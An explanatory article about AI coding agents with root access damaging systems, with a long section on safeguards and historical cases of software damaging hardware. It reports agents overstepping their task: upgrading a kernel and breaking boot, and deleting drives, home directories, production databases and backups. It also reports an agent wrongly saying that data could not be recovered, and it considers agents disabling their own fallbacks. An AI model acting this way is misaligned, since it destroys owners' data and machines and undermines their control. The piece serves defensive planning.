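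Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence*, which quotes The Register, describes how the agent scanned the network, tried several tools and finally connected. Shlegeris had expected it to stop there, since the request was complete, but it looked around the system and began upgrading software, including the kernel. It also investigated why the package manager was slow. When the upgrade finished, the agent found that the machine did not have the new kernel and edited the configuration of GRUB, the usual bootloader on Linux PCs. It may only have noticed that the old kernel was still running, which is normal until a reboot.

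Shlegeris came back after ten minutes, saw what had happened and was "amused enough to just let it continue". The agent then rebooted the desktop, and it no longer started.

The request didn't say where the agent should stop. A Slashdot commenter quotes instructions from the agent's prompt that would have encouraged it to keep going, including one to "just continue rather than asking the user something". If the quotation is accurate, the agent's behaviour is less surprising than the headlines suggested. Neowin's summary says that updating software was part of the task, but the post mentions only the connection.

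SSH keys let the agent log in without a password, and its account could use `sudo`, so it did not have to break into anything. Since it installed a kernel while nobody was at the keyboard, `sudo` probably did not ask for a password either.

Some headlines wrongly said that the agent had bricked the computer. The two accounts mention changes only to software packages and a configuration file, so Shlegeris should have been able to start the desktop from a USB stick and repair GRUB or reinstall Ubuntu.

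SER, a pseudonymous Linux user, made a similar repair in less than an hour. After a remote upgrade, the machine went straight to its firmware menu. SER started it from an Arch Linux USB stick, mounted its disk, switched into the installed system, ran the upgrade again and rebuilt the files that the kernel needs early in startup. SER spent most of that time working out which tool the machine used to build those files and where its boot partition should be mounted. An owner can save that time by writing both down before giving an agent root access.

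### Erased drives

Two users have reported that Antigravity, Google's coding tool, erased a whole drive. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* records the first case, from 27 November 2025, in which a user known as Tassos M reported that the agent was supposed to clear a project's cache but ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, which deletes everything on the D: drive without asking for confirmation. His attempts to recover the files largely failed. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* reports that he was using Turbo mode, in which the agent runs commands without waiting for approval. OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025) describes him as a photographer from Greece, though TechRadar calls him a developer. In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a Google spokesperson said the company was aware of the report and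 "actively investigating".

The second account is *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum about a Windows 11 laptop. On 21 July 2026 an automated download failed, and the user told the agent to delete that session's working folders and start again. The user says the agent erased the C: drive, which held Windows and the user's files. According to the agent's explanation, quoted in the thread, the cause was the command `rmdir /s /q \`. This is plausible because a lone backslash means the top level of the current drive, but a model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence. Most of the people who replied were other users, and some blamed the owner for granting too much access.

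The user's account changes during the thread. In the first message, the user wrote that decades of files were unrecoverable and blamed automatic execution. In a later one, the user wrote that most of the files had come back from the cloud and described frequent permission requests that they had become used to approving. The user also reinstalled the motherboard's firmware, though deleting files from a disk does not normally damage firmware.

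The agent advised the user to switch the laptop off and try recovery software, because deleted data stays on a disk until something overwrites it. This is good advice for a magnetic disk, but most recent laptops have solid-state drives. Windows sends the drive a list of free blocks, and the drive may erase them within minutes.

OpenAI's agent had a similar problem in the same month. Willison quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had deleted files unexpectedly. On Linux and macOS, the variable `HOME` holds the location of the user's own directory. The model tried to point it to a temporary directory, then mistakenly deleted the user's real directory. This would happen, for instance, if the change applied in one shell and the deletion ran in another. In most cases, the model had full access and no sandbox. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user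 files when given full access*, OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare and promised extra safeguards.

In all three cases, either the owner wanted something deleted or the agent was cleaning up after itself, and the command specified the wrong location. Shlegeris's agent instead took on a new task, a system upgrade. Limiting where an agent can delete would help with the first kind of mistake but would not have stopped the upgrade.

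### How often agents do what nobody asked

Several groups measured unrequested actions in 2026, but their definitions differ so much that the results are hard to combine. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) sensibly classes an action as unintended excess if it goes beyond the task, such as deleting unrelated files in the same directory when the user asked the agent only to delete its temporary files.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, ran about 7,500 harmless tasks with four harnesses and six models. In one task, the agent had to tidy a directory containing two pieces of rubbish, two project files and `.env.old`, which held the only copy of some production passwords. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. The paper's count of overeager runs includes some that destroyed nothing, because a run counted if the agent changed anything outside the authorised scope or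 read a file marked as sensitive.

The average rate of overeager runs across the combinations of harness and model was 10.8 per cent, ranging from 0.2 to 27.7 per cent. Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7 per cent of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1 per cent in OpenHands, a harness that asks before continuing. In a smaller set of paired tasks, removing a paragraph that stated what the user had authorised raised Sonnet's rate in Claude Code from 3.9 to 15.8 per cent. When people checked a sample of 50 runs, they disagreed with about a quarter of the positive verdicts, and all the disputed verdicts were in one type of task.

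OpenHands came out worst in a second study, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Of its 10,000 runs, 19.51 per cent were overeager, and the rate for Sonnet 4.6 in OpenHands reached 42.8 per cent. The study counted any file added or removed without a request as overeager, even if the user would have accepted the change. It also added small nudges towards overreach and gave more runs to the scenarios that had already triggered it. The 19.51 per cent therefore measures how often the method can provoke overreach, as the paper's limitations section acknowledges, and is a poor guide to ordinary use. Because the two studies' rankings are reversed, it would also be unwise to choose a harness based on either one.

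*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports damage closer to what happened on Shlegeris's desktop. On system tasks, agents damaged the integrity of their environment in up to 53 per cent of cases, for example by installing software that the task did not need. On file-management tasks, they modified unrelated files in up to 21.5 per cent of cases. Both figures are maximums, so most combinations had lower rates.

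*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 sessions of real work. Agents did more than they were asked in 10.20 per cent of cases, a figure that appears to cover only the episodes in which something went wrong, not all sessions. Much of the excess was unrequested code, which a developer can easily undo.

OpenAI tested whether its models could finish a task without overwriting changes that testers had planted to get in the way. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports scores for avoiding overwrites of 0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.73 for the small Luna model and 0.88 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had previously added cautious instructions to the prompt but left them out for GPT-5.6, which may explain part of the drop. In simulations of OpenAI's internal coding work, Sol also took seriously harmful actions more often than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI says the rates remain low. In one real case,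 a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it cleaned up three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work.

Anthropic's models have improved on its test of destructive actions in production systems. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, gives failure rates of 25.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 0.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. But Anthropic says that the later Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions. At a failure rate of 0.8 per cent, an agent that did 100 independent tasks, each as risky as those in the test, would have about a 55 per cent chance (1 − 0.992^100) of taking at least one destructive action. Ordinary tasks are probably less risky than ones designed to expose the problem.

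None of these studies had agents replace kernels or edit bootloaders, so laptop owners have to plan for unbootable machines without any measurement of how often agents cause them.

### Starting a new kernel once

Most of the trouble comes from making a new kernel the default before it has ever started. The usual precaution is to give the new kernel one chance and return to the old one unless the new one proves itself. On a Linux PC with GRUB, the steps are:

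1. Keep the working kernel installed and leave it as the default. Give the new kernel a different version name, because a rebuild under the same name overwrites the old kernel's modules.
2. Select the new kernel for the next start only. The command `grub-reboot` records the choice, and GRUB erases it just before starting that kernel.
3. Set a hardware watchdog, a timer that resets the machine unless software keeps restarting the countdown. The new kernel should start it as early as possible.
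4. After startup, run a fixed health check. If it fails, reboot.
5. Make the new kernel the default only after the check has passed, and keep the old one anyway.

The old kernel is useful only if someone or something can select it. In *Ubuntu kernel upgrade borked my machine*, Holmes describes a computer that got stuck at disk decryption after a kernel upgrade. It took him an hour and a half to find the cause and reach the GRUB menu, where choosing the old kernel solved the problem. The menu's timeout was zero, and he raised it to five seconds.

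Bootloaders can also rank an older kernel above a newer one. *Debian testing kernel update snafu* (La Vita è Bear, 2026) reports that GRUB ranked version 6.19.6+deb14 above 6.19.6+deb14+1, probably because of the way it sorts text. An agent should therefore select a kernel by its full name.

The health check should cover whatever the next step depends on. SecureDrop is a system for receiving documents from journalists' sources. Its guide *Troubleshooting Kernel Updates* tells administrators to log in and then test the network, since a new kernel may lack the driver for the network card. For an on-device agent, the check should also confirm that the disk is writable and that the harness can reach its model. A short check cannot catch a fault that takes days to appear.

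Some bootloaders give a new kernel several attempts to boot instead of one. They keep a counter that starts at three, for example, and subtract one before each attempt. A successful health check removes the counter. If the counter reaches zero, the bootloader prefers the old kernel from then on. Several attempts are useful for routine updates, where a power cut could spoil a single attempt, but with an experimental driver they mostly lead to more hangs.

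### One failed boot

Suppose an on-device agent has changed a laptop's display driver and built it into kernel B. Kernel A works and is the default. The times below are invented but realistic.

By 22:00:00 the agent has written its notes to disk, selected B for one start and ordered a reboot. At 22:00:20 GRUB erases the selection and starts B, which sets the watchdog to 60 seconds. At 22:00:30 the driver reads a register in an unpowered part of the chip, and every processor stops. The kernel can no longer restart the countdown, so at 22:01:30 the watchdog resets the laptop.

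GRUB now finds no special selection and starts A. By 22:02:20 the harness is running again, and the agent can tell from its record of attempts that B failed. With a boot counter set to three, the laptop would have hung twice more, adding another three minutes.

If B had started normally but without Wi-Fi, the watchdog would not have helped, because the software that restarts its countdown would still have been working. The health check would have had to detect that the model was unreachable and reboot into A.

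This sequence doesn't handle every failure. On many machines, the firmware switches the watchdog timer off during a restart, so if B freezes before it starts the watchdog, nothing resets the laptop and somebody has to hold down the power button. GRUB has already erased the selection by then, so A starts next. On some disk arrangements, including many RAID and LVM volumes, GRUB can read its stored selection but not erase it, so B would start every time. An owner can check for this problem by running the whole sequence once with two working kernels.

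A laptop with an encrypted disk may require a passphrase at every start. If so, an overnight restart will stop at the prompt until the owner wakes up and enters it, even if every automatic step works.

### Two-slot systems and snapshots

A spare kernel does not help if the upgrade has damaged other parts of the operating system. Android phones, Chromebooks and many embedded devices guard against this by keeping two complete copies of the operating system in separate slots. An update goes into the unused slot, and the bootloader tries that slot a limited number of times. If the new system never reports success, the bootloader returns to the other slot.

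This would have suited Shlegeris's desktop, because the agent's upgrade would have left the running system unchanged. It uses twice the disk space for the system, and ordinary Linux installations do not include it. The slots usually share the owner's files, so switching slots does not restore any that were deleted. A new version of a program may also convert those files to a format that the old version cannot read.

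A snapshot records the state of a file system at one moment. File systems such as Btrfs and ZFS can take one in seconds, because they copy nothing at first and keep the old data when something changes. The owner can return to the snapshot after a bad upgrade or copy individual files out of it. An agent's harness could take one before every command that runs as root.

The snapshot's contents are worth checking because some tools omit the home directory by default, and that is where GPT-5.6 did its damage. The boot partition often uses a simple file system that doesn't support snapshots. If the kernel is stored there, restoring a snapshot can leave the newer kernel running with an older system that lacks its modules, and the machine may then start without its network or not start at all. Snapshots also cannot undo firmware changes, and they are lost if the disk fails.

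### Backups the agent cannot delete

Files survive the loss of a disk only if there is a copy elsewhere, and the agent must not be able to reach that copy. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, says an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database and all backups of its storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds and one request to the hosting provider. According to Slashdot, the agent had found an access token that allowed the request, and some of PocketOS's customers could not find records for people who had come to collect their cars.

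An on-device agent can do the same to a home backup. If the laptop sends its files to a server every night, the server's password is somewhere on the laptop, and root can read it. It is safer for the server to log in to the laptop and collect the files, or to accept new backups but refuse to delete old ones. An external disk is also safe while it is unplugged.

Cloud synchronisation saved most of the files in the July Antigravity case, but it is less dependable than a backup because it also copies deletions. Recovery then depends on how long the service keeps deleted files.

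Recovery is worth trying even if an agent says it is impossible. In 2025 an agent made by Replit deleted a customer's production database, and the customer was told it could not be restored. A rollback restored it, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

### Serial consoles and remote power

A second computer connected by a serial line can record a crash and, if the owner has configured GRUB to use the line, choose a kernel from the boot menu. An SSH connection cannot do this because the network is not yet running. Many servers also have a small, separate computer built in that provides a console, switches the power remotely and keeps working when the main system has crashed.

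For an ordinary desktop, a remotely switched socket is a cheap substitute, and it also resets devices that stay powered during an ordinary restart. The desktop's firmware has to be set to start the machine when power returns, or the socket will only turn it off. The socket doesn't work for a laptop, because the battery keeps it running. A person or another machine has to operate the switch, since an agent running on the desktop will already have stopped, and a script that doesn't wait long enough could cut the power during a firmware write.

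### When the agent can edit the fallback

An agent with root access can disable almost every measure described so far, even without being hostile. When the boot partition is full, it might mistake an old kernel for rubbish, as the agents in Qu and Zhang's test did with `.env.old`. Shlegeris's agent edited GRUB's configuration, which all the installed kernels share, so a spare kernel might not have helped him.

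| Measure | What an agent with root can do to it | A version out of its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Old kernel | Delete it to free space | A kernel on a USB stick |
| One-time start | Make the new kernel the default, or break the shared menu | A bootloader on write-protected storage |
| Health check and boot counter | Mark a broken kernel as good | A check that a second computer runs |
| Watchdog | Turn it off, or keep it satisfied with a script that tests nothing | A second computer that watches for a signal and cuts the power |
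| Second slot | Write to both slots | A system image on another machine |
| Snapshots | Delete them | Copies on another machine |
| Backups | Delete them with the stored password | A server that collects the files itself |
| Remote power | Switch it, if the password is on the machine | A switch on a separate account |

Permission rules outside the model could keep the agent away from some of these, and would have blocked the upgrade on Shlegeris's desktop and the deletions on both Antigravity drives. Most of the safer versions in the table need a second computer, which the owner of a single laptop may not have. That owner can still keep a backup disk and a rescue USB stick in a drawer. It is important to test that the laptop boots from the stick before the agent starts work. Holmes learned only when his machine failed that an apparent firmware bug kept him from putting a USB stick first in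 the boot order.

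## How software can permanently damage hardware

A rescue USB stick can repair a laptop only if the laptop's firmware still works well enough to boot from the stick. Software can damage that firmware, overheat components or wear them out. Linux users were reporting such damage by 2001, and an agent with root access could cause most of the same damage.

In some cases, the components are undamaged but a memory chip has the wrong contents. The manufacturer, or someone with the equipment to program the chip directly, can often fix this. In other cases, a part has physically failed and needs replacing. Either repair can cost more than a cheap laptop is worth, so the difference may not matter much to its owner.

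### Overwritten firmware

Most devices keep their firmware in flash memory, which they must erase a block at a time before writing anything new. If the power fails before the write finishes, the block holds only part of a program, which can disable the device. A complete write can do the same if the new firmware has a bug or is meant for a different device model.

Faulty firmware often gives no warning, because the device may still be running an earlier copy from ordinary memory and will work normally until it restarts. Before restarting, an agent can detect a faulty write by reading the chip back and comparing its contents with the intended file, but this won't reveal errors in the file itself.

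The usual protections for firmware are a write lock, a second copy, and a small recovery program in memory that software cannot change. Apple's M1 Macs have such a recovery program. Asahi Linux's *Developer Quick Start Guide*, an early manual that the project now marks as largely obsolete, calls these Macs "effectively unbrickable" as long as nobody writes to one flash chip on the main board. The owner can restore one from a second Mac even after wiping its internal drive. But the flash chip also stores the machine's identity and calibration data, which only Apple can put back. The developers therefore discouraged listing the chip in the hardware description that Linux receives at startup, so that no driver would try to use it.

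### The network cards of 2008

In 2008, test versions of Linux 2.6.27 began to corrupt a small memory on some Intel network cards. The cards stopped working because this memory held data they needed, such as their network address. The first report appeared on 8 August, and distributors took over a month to respond (Corbet, 2008, *e1000e and the joy of development kernels*).

The developers had trouble finding the cause because every failed test could ruin a card. Jiri Kosina, a kernel developer, wrote on the mailing list that "you have only one attempt to test potential fix". One theory was that the program that draws the Linux desktop was responsible, because graphics crashes and card failures seemed to occur together. Another was that two parts of the kernel were using the memory at once, which had been the fault in an older Intel driver.

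Both theories were wrong. The cause was ftrace, a tool that traces the kernel's function calls by editing the kernel's code while it runs. Rostedt (2008), in *[PATCH -stable] disable CONFIG_DYNAMIC_FTRACE due to possible memory corruption on module unload*, explained the mistake, and a comment on Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug tracker, lists the steps:

1. A module loads and runs its startup code. Ftrace records the code's address so that it can edit the code later.
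2. The kernel discards the startup code, which it needs only once, but ftrace keeps the address.
3. The network driver loads and asks the kernel for some addresses through which it can reach the card's registers. The kernel assigns it the ones the discarded code had used.
4. Ftrace goes back to edit the code and writes to the card's registers instead.

Ftrace used an instruction that should change memory only if the memory holds an expected value. On device registers, the instruction's result is undefined, and here it effectively wrote random values. Depending on the value written, the card changed a few bytes of its memory or erased a whole block. Nobody could notice the damage until the network driver next loaded.

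An agent working on an unrelated module could damage a card in the same way. After the next reboot, it would find the card dead and probably blame its latest change.

According to a second Launchpad comment, the network driver was also at fault because it left the card in a state where any stray write could ruin it. Torvalds blamed the hardware for apparently having no lock. Jesse Brandeburg of Intel replied that it did have one, but that Intel's guide for firmware writers did not tell them to set it. About two weeks before Rostedt explained the cause, Brandeburg promised a patch that would set the lock from Linux. *Intel e1000e Corruption Fixed* (Jaeger, 2008) reports that openSUSE, a version of Linux, received no new bug reports after its own patches protected the memory. A lock is especially useful during experiments because it works even when nobody knows which code is misbehaving.

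A firmware update might revive a damaged card, but the owner might well need a new one, according to Launchpad's *2.6.27 e1000e driver places Intel ICH8 and ICH9 gigE chipsets at risk*. Dave Airlie, the graphics maintainer, tried to restore his laptop's card with a copy of the memory from an equivalent laptop's card, and after that his laptop would not start. Corbet passes on better advice, to save a copy of the card's own memory before trying the new kernel. An agent should likewise save a copy of any configuration memory it can read before it experiments, and should treat a repair as another risky write.

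### UEFI variables

The firmware on modern PCs follows a standard called UEFI and keeps its settings in small named records called variables. These are usually stored on the same flash chip as the firmware, and the operating system can add, change and delete them.

Some Samsung laptops stopped starting when their storage for UEFI variables became too full. The Register's *How to survive a UEFI BOOT-OF-DEATH on Samsung laptops* (2013) puts the danger point at 50 per cent. Matthew Garrett, a developer, traced how Linux had triggered the problem. A driver for Samsung laptops seemed to make the firmware write to a forbidden area of memory, and the processor reported a serious error. Linux's pstore then saved the error log in UEFI variables, and the extra data disabled the laptop. An agent that experiments with drivers causes a lot of crashes and may depend on pstore to record them.

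Windows could also do this. bit-tech's *Linux acquitted in Samsung laptop UEFI deaths* quotes Garrett's account of disabling a Samsung laptop using only Windows. Reports differ on how to revive a disabled laptop. bit-tech describes rewriting the firmware with factory equipment, while Walton (2013), in *Samsung Laptop UEFI Bugs*, says that disconnecting the power and the small battery that preserves the settings appeared to be enough.

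The kernel developers needed several attempts to make Linux safe on these laptops. They stopped the Samsung driver from loading on UEFI machines, as Fleming (2013), in *[PATCH 3/3] samsung-laptop*, proposed, but other programs could still fill the storage. They then made Linux refuse any write that would fill more than 50 per cent of it. But deleting a variable only marks it as inactive, and the firmware may still count its space as used, so Linux could refuse writes even after variables had been deleted. Samsung then told the developers that 5 KB of free space was enough. Some firmware frees the space of deleted variables only when a write does not fit, so Linux now tries to create a variable that is too large, checks whether the firmware has freed any space, and refuses the real write if it has not. Garrett said this worked in every case he had tested but might still break other machines.

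The warning sign is an out-of-space error when creating a new variable. An agent might respond by deleting old variables, which is also dangerous. Linux presents the variables as files, so a command that deletes every file on the system can delete them too. Jones reported in *efi*, the note to a kernel change, that such commands were bricking people's laptops. Some manufacturers had used the variables to store data that the firmware needed at startup and could not recreate.

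The kernel now blocks changes to nearly all variables by default, because sorting the safe ones from the unsafe ones was impractical. If an agent had repeated GPT-5.6's mistake of deleting the wrong directory, but at the top level of a Linux system, this block would probably have saved the laptop. It protects only against accidents, because root can remove it from any variable, and an agent that treats an error message as an obstacle to get around might do that.

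### A probe that damaged ThinkPads

Roszkowski (2001), in */usr/sbin/sensors-detect corrupts firmware*, reported that his IBM ThinkPad 570 would no longer start after he ran a script that looks for temperature and fan sensors. The machine stopped with the message "0188: Invalid RFID Serialization Area".

The script belonged to lm-sensors, a set of Linux tools for reading sensors. It checked for chips on a slow two-wire bus by sending a command to each address and waiting for a response. The command, called a quick write, carries no data and should never change the contents of a memory chip. lm-sensors' *README.thinkpad* explains that some ThinkPads contained an unusual memory chip that corrupted its own contents when it received this command, probably because of a flaw in the chip. At the next start, the firmware found that the contents' checksum, a number calculated from the data, was wrong,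 and stopped the startup.

An agent could easily make the same mistake, because identifying the chips in a machine is normally a safe first step. Here that step disabled the laptop, and the owner had no warning until the reboot. In July 2002 the kernel developer Alan Cox asked on the mailing list whether the software still damaged ThinkPads so badly that owners had to pay IBM to repair them.

The lm-sensors developers released a safer version that September, 13 months after Roszkowski's report. Its bus driver would not run on any IBM machine. According to the Linux kernel documentation, blocking them all was the only safe choice because nobody had a list of the affected models. The developers later changed the detection script to read a byte, instead of using a quick write, at the addresses where memory chips usually sit. Even then, they advised ThinkPad owners not to install lm-sensors,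 partly because they had not tested the changes heavily.

An agent that finds an old script or forum post may not know about such exceptions. It is better to search for the exact model and the name of the bus before probing, and to use the kernel's sensor drivers if there are any.

### Damage that leaves the laptop running

Ubuntu 17.10, released in 2017, included a driver for the chip that stores the firmware, and on some laptops the driver left that chip read-only. The Launchpad bug report *corrupted BIOS due to Intel SPI bug in kernel* lists symptoms including firmware settings that would not save and being unable to start from a USB stick. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, withdrew the download.

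CNX Software's *Ubuntu 17.10 May Corrupt the BIOS on Some Lenovo, Acer, Dell* (2017) points out that many owners may not have noticed the fault, because the installed system still started normally. Nico, a Toshiba owner, noticed that he could not save his settings but thought a small battery was failing. He writes that he connected the fault with Ubuntu only after reading about the bug (Nico (2017), in *[Bug 1734147] Re*).

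There was a fix, but the owner could apply it only if the laptop still started. A laptop in this state can no longer start from a USB rescue stick, without anyone knowing, and the next bad kernel could leave it with no way to start. After any experiment involving the firmware's chip or variables, it is worth checking for this fault by saving a harmless firmware setting, restarting to see whether it was kept, and starting once from the USB stick.

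### Speakers

A speaker moves its cone by passing current through a coil of thin wire. The current also heats the coil, and too much can melt it. A loud, low note can also push the cone too far. Texas Instruments (2025), which makes amplifier chips, describes software that estimates the coil's temperature and the cone's movement and lowers the volume when either gets too high.

Many devices have this protection in the amplifier or its firmware. Apple puts it in macOS instead, so a Mac running another operating system loses it. Asahi Linux's *speakersafetyd* (2022) warns that other vendors increasingly do the same, which puts owners "at serious risk of permanently destroying their expensive devices" if they install their own software.

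Without protection, the speakers are safe only at low volume. In a post quoted by Devtalk's *A reason why Mac speakers sound better and louder than most*, Hector Martin, the founder of Asahi Linux, put the always-safe level for one 14-inch MacBook Pro at 14 decibels below the maximum. That is about one twenty-fifth of full power. He estimated that the tweeters, the small speakers for high notes, briefly handle two to four times the power that would melt them if sustained.

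A simplified formula shows why short bursts are safe. If a coil starts at temperature *T*₀ and receives constant power *P*, its temperature after time *t* is:

*T* = *T*₀ + *P* × *R* × (1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*))

*R* is the number of degrees each watt eventually adds, and *τ* is the time constant for the coil's warming. At *k* times the power it could withstand indefinitely, the coil reaches its limit after *τ* × ln(*k*/(*k* − 1)). For example, if *τ* were 2 seconds, a coil at twice its sustainable power would reach the limit in 1.4 seconds, and one at four times that power would reach it in 0.6 seconds.

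An agent often needs several seconds to read a result and issue its next command, so it can't monitor a speaker's temperature quickly enough to protect it. Asahi Linux protects speakers with a background program called speakersafetyd. The amplifier measures the coil's voltage and current, and the program uses them to calculate the temperature with a two-stage version of this model, which also covers the magnet. According to Linux Mint's *speakersafetyd*, the kernel keeps the volume low until the program is running and lowers it again if the program fails.

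If the program has to reduce the volume by more than 7 decibels, it treats this as a fault, and the sound stops for about a second before returning at a lower level. Asahi Linux advises users who notice this to stop playback, let the speakers cool and report the fault. It also warns that forcing the speakers on for an unsupported model may destroy them. An agent asked to "get the sound working" could well find a way to force them on and try it.

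A bug elsewhere in the system can also endanger the speakers. Asahi Linux's *M1 Series Feature Support* describes a fault in an audio plugin that produced bursts at full volume and could have damaged the speakers. In *SW:Speakers Test Cases*, Asahi Linux's developers ask that only developers with a repair plan play one particularly harsh test track. The same page relays a second-hand report that another song damaged the speakers of a ThinkPad X13s.

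### Voltage and fans

Too high a voltage can break down the thin insulating layers inside a chip. A large excess can do this almost at once, while a smaller one may shorten the chip's life without obvious symptoms. Too low a voltage usually causes crashes or wrong results but no lasting damage.

On many small boards, the kernel uses a file to look up which voltage each part needs. If an agent copies the file from a similar board, one wrong line can make the board supply 3.3 volts to a part designed for 1.8. The file still compiles, and the part may fail before the agent can measure anything. The agent should check each voltage against the board's circuit diagram. If there is no diagram, it should leave the line out. PCs are usually safer because their firmware sets most of the voltages, but overclocking tools can change some of them.

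Software can overheat a laptop by slowing or stopping its fan. The Linux kernel's *ThinkPad ACPI Extras Driver*, for example, gives software access to a laptop's fan and sensors. A modern processor limits the danger to itself by slowing down as it heats up and switching off at a critical temperature. Nearby parts, such as the battery and the disk, may not have the same protection, and long periods of heat age them.

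If an agent slows the fan of the machine it runs on for a test and the machine then hangs, the fan may stay slow until someone cuts the power. Some drivers have a timer that returns the fan to automatic control unless software keeps renewing the manual setting. The agent should turn this timer on before it changes the fan speed, and stop experimenting if temperatures rise, clock speeds fall or the machine suddenly shuts down.

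Hardware makers can remove some of these dangers. Torvalds recalled, in a message quoted by HUP's *Feltehetően megtalálták az e1000e korrupcióért felelős bugot*, that software could once "fry some monitors" by sending them signals outside their range, until monitor makers fixed the problem.

### Flash wear

Each time a flash chip erases a block, it slightly damages the insulation that holds the stored charge. After enough erases, the block no longer keeps data reliably. A solid-state drive spreads its writes over all its blocks so no single block wears out early. Manufacturers rate a drive's endurance by the total amount of data a computer can write to it.

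Repeated kernel builds can quickly use up the amount of writing a drive is rated for. Suppose an agent makes 40 full builds a day and each writes 25 GB. That is 1 TB a day, so a drive rated for 150 TB reaches its rating in 150 days. A drive does not stop working at its rating, and many last much longer, but the manufacturer no longer guarantees it.

An agent can easily reduce this wear by rebuilding only the files that changed. If each build then writes 0.5 GB, 40 builds a day write 20 GB, and the same drive lasts more than 20 years. A machine with enough memory can also keep the build files in memory and write almost nothing to the disk. Most drives report how much of their rated life they have used, so an agent can check the figure each day and calculate how fast it is rising.

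The small chips that store firmware and settings often cannot spread the wear across blocks. Many are rated for roughly 100,000 erases per block. An agent that restarted the machine 40 times a day and changed one setting each time would take almost seven years to reach that limit, but a faulty script that rewrote the same block every second would reach it in 28 hours. SD cards, which many small boards use as their main disk, vary a lot in how well they spread wear and often fail without warning.

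### Five peripherals in 13 hours

Writing firmware to an undocumented device used to require someone to study that model for a long time. Schlarp's *Everything I own, owned* shows how much of that work an agent can now do. Schlarp is a senior security engineer at Amazon, according to TechRadar's *Amazon security engineer hacks PC accessories with Claude Opus*.

In 2026 he gave Claude Opus 5 the firmware and update program for five devices on or near his desk. He asked it to document everything, work out the update method and write a replacement for the update program. At first the agent could interact with the devices only in ways that didn't change them. The work on all five took the agent about 13 hours and 98 prompts from him, over two weeks of evenings.

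| Device | Agent hours | Prompts | Check on new firmware | Modified firmware written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insta360 webcam | 3.7 | 33 | Checksum | Yes |
| ASUS monitor | 1.2 | 13 | Checksum | No |
| Shure microphone | 4.2 | 32 | No real protection | None reported |
| Elgato video capture stick | 1.5 | 10 | No protection | None reported |
| Elgato lamp | 2.4 | 10 | Signature | Yes |

A checksum detects accidental damage, but anyone who changes the firmware can calculate a new one. Creating a valid signature requires a secret key that only the manufacturer has. The lamp was the only device that required a signature, and it checked the signature only while installing an update, not each time it started. Claude found a flaw that made it possible to bypass the check, and Schlarp confirmed this by installing a version of the firmware that changed only the lamp's name.

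Schlarp left the capture stick to the agent overnight and found a working update program in the morning. He was more cautious with the monitor. He wanted to remove a message that kept reminding him to run a cleaning routine, and Claude found the code responsible, but he had not yet "been brave enough" to write the change to an expensive monitor. The monitor keeps two copies of its firmware, which should help if a write fails halfway. The second copy may not help if the changed firmware starts normally and then drives the panel incorrectly.

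Schlarp does not report breaking any of the five devices from his desk. This is weak evidence of how often other people would break theirs, because he is an expert, the sample is small, and especially because he wrote modified firmware to only two of the devices.

### Why altered firmware is a lasting security problem

Schlarp's modified firmware kept the webcam's green light off during recording. He could also control the microphone's mute light regardless of whether the microphone was muted. Someone else with access to the computer could make the same changes without the owner's knowledge.

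Altered firmware survives reinstalling the operating system and moves with the device to the next computer. Antivirus programs normally examine the computer's files, not the memory of a webcam. Even a new update from the manufacturer may not remove the alteration, since on many devices the installed firmware carries out the update and could falsely report success. Schlarp worries that a microphone could act as a keyboard and type commands while nobody is watching. Operating systems generally accept input from a new keyboard as soon as it appears.

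People once associated this kind of attack with governments, because attacking each device model took so much work. Schlarp now assumes that any device attached to a computer could contain malicious firmware. He told the manufacturers what he had found, but owners of older devices may never receive a fix.

Firmware that an agent changed for a good reason creates a smaller version of the same problem, because a year later the owner may be unable to tell the agent's change from an attacker's. Keeping the original file, the modified file and a list of the differences lets the owner check, as long as the firmware can be read back from the device.

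Signatures would prevent much of this, along with many accidental writes of the wrong file. They would also stop owners from repairing or improving devices that the manufacturer has abandoned, a freedom Schlarp values. A physical switch that permits firmware writes would be better both for preventing unwanted writes and for preserving that freedom, because neither an attacker nor an agent could press it remotely.

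### How small risks add up

Schlarp's caution with the monitor also makes sense because the risk of disabling it grows with repeated firmware writes. As with repeated starts, if each write independently has a probability *p* of disabling the device, the probability of losing it within *n* writes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose each write has a 0.1 per cent risk of permanently damaging the device. That risk is probably acceptable for one write. Over 500 writes, the total risk is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39 per cent, and over 693 writes it reaches 50 per cent. To keep the total for 500 writes below 1 per cent, the risk per write would have to be about 0.002 per cent.

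A person might write firmware to a chip a few times a year, but an agent that tests every idea this way could reach 500 writes in a couple of weeks. On devices that allow it, loading experimental firmware into ordinary memory avoids most of these writes, as Pokhilko's repair did.

Real writes are not fully independent. Writing the same tested firmware file a hundred times is less risky than writing a hundred new ones, because a bug in the firmware is often a bigger danger than a failed write. The calculation is still a good reason not to judge an experiment by the risk of a single attempt.

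### Has an agent destroyed any hardware?

There is no widely reported, confirmed case of a coding agent permanently destroying hardware. A less prominent case could easily exist.

The reported cases that come closest to permanent damage were recoverable. jakewalklate describes a printer that became unreachable after Claude's changes because a program stuck in a loop was using its only processor core. Claude apologised for bricking it and had no further ideas. People who modify the same printer then told the owner about a recovery mode in its Rockchip processor that accepts instructions over USB without using the installed software, and the printer recovered. In *I let AI fix my printer* (onlydole, 2026), Claude "bricked" a printer's Wi-Fi three times, but it had only broken the settings.

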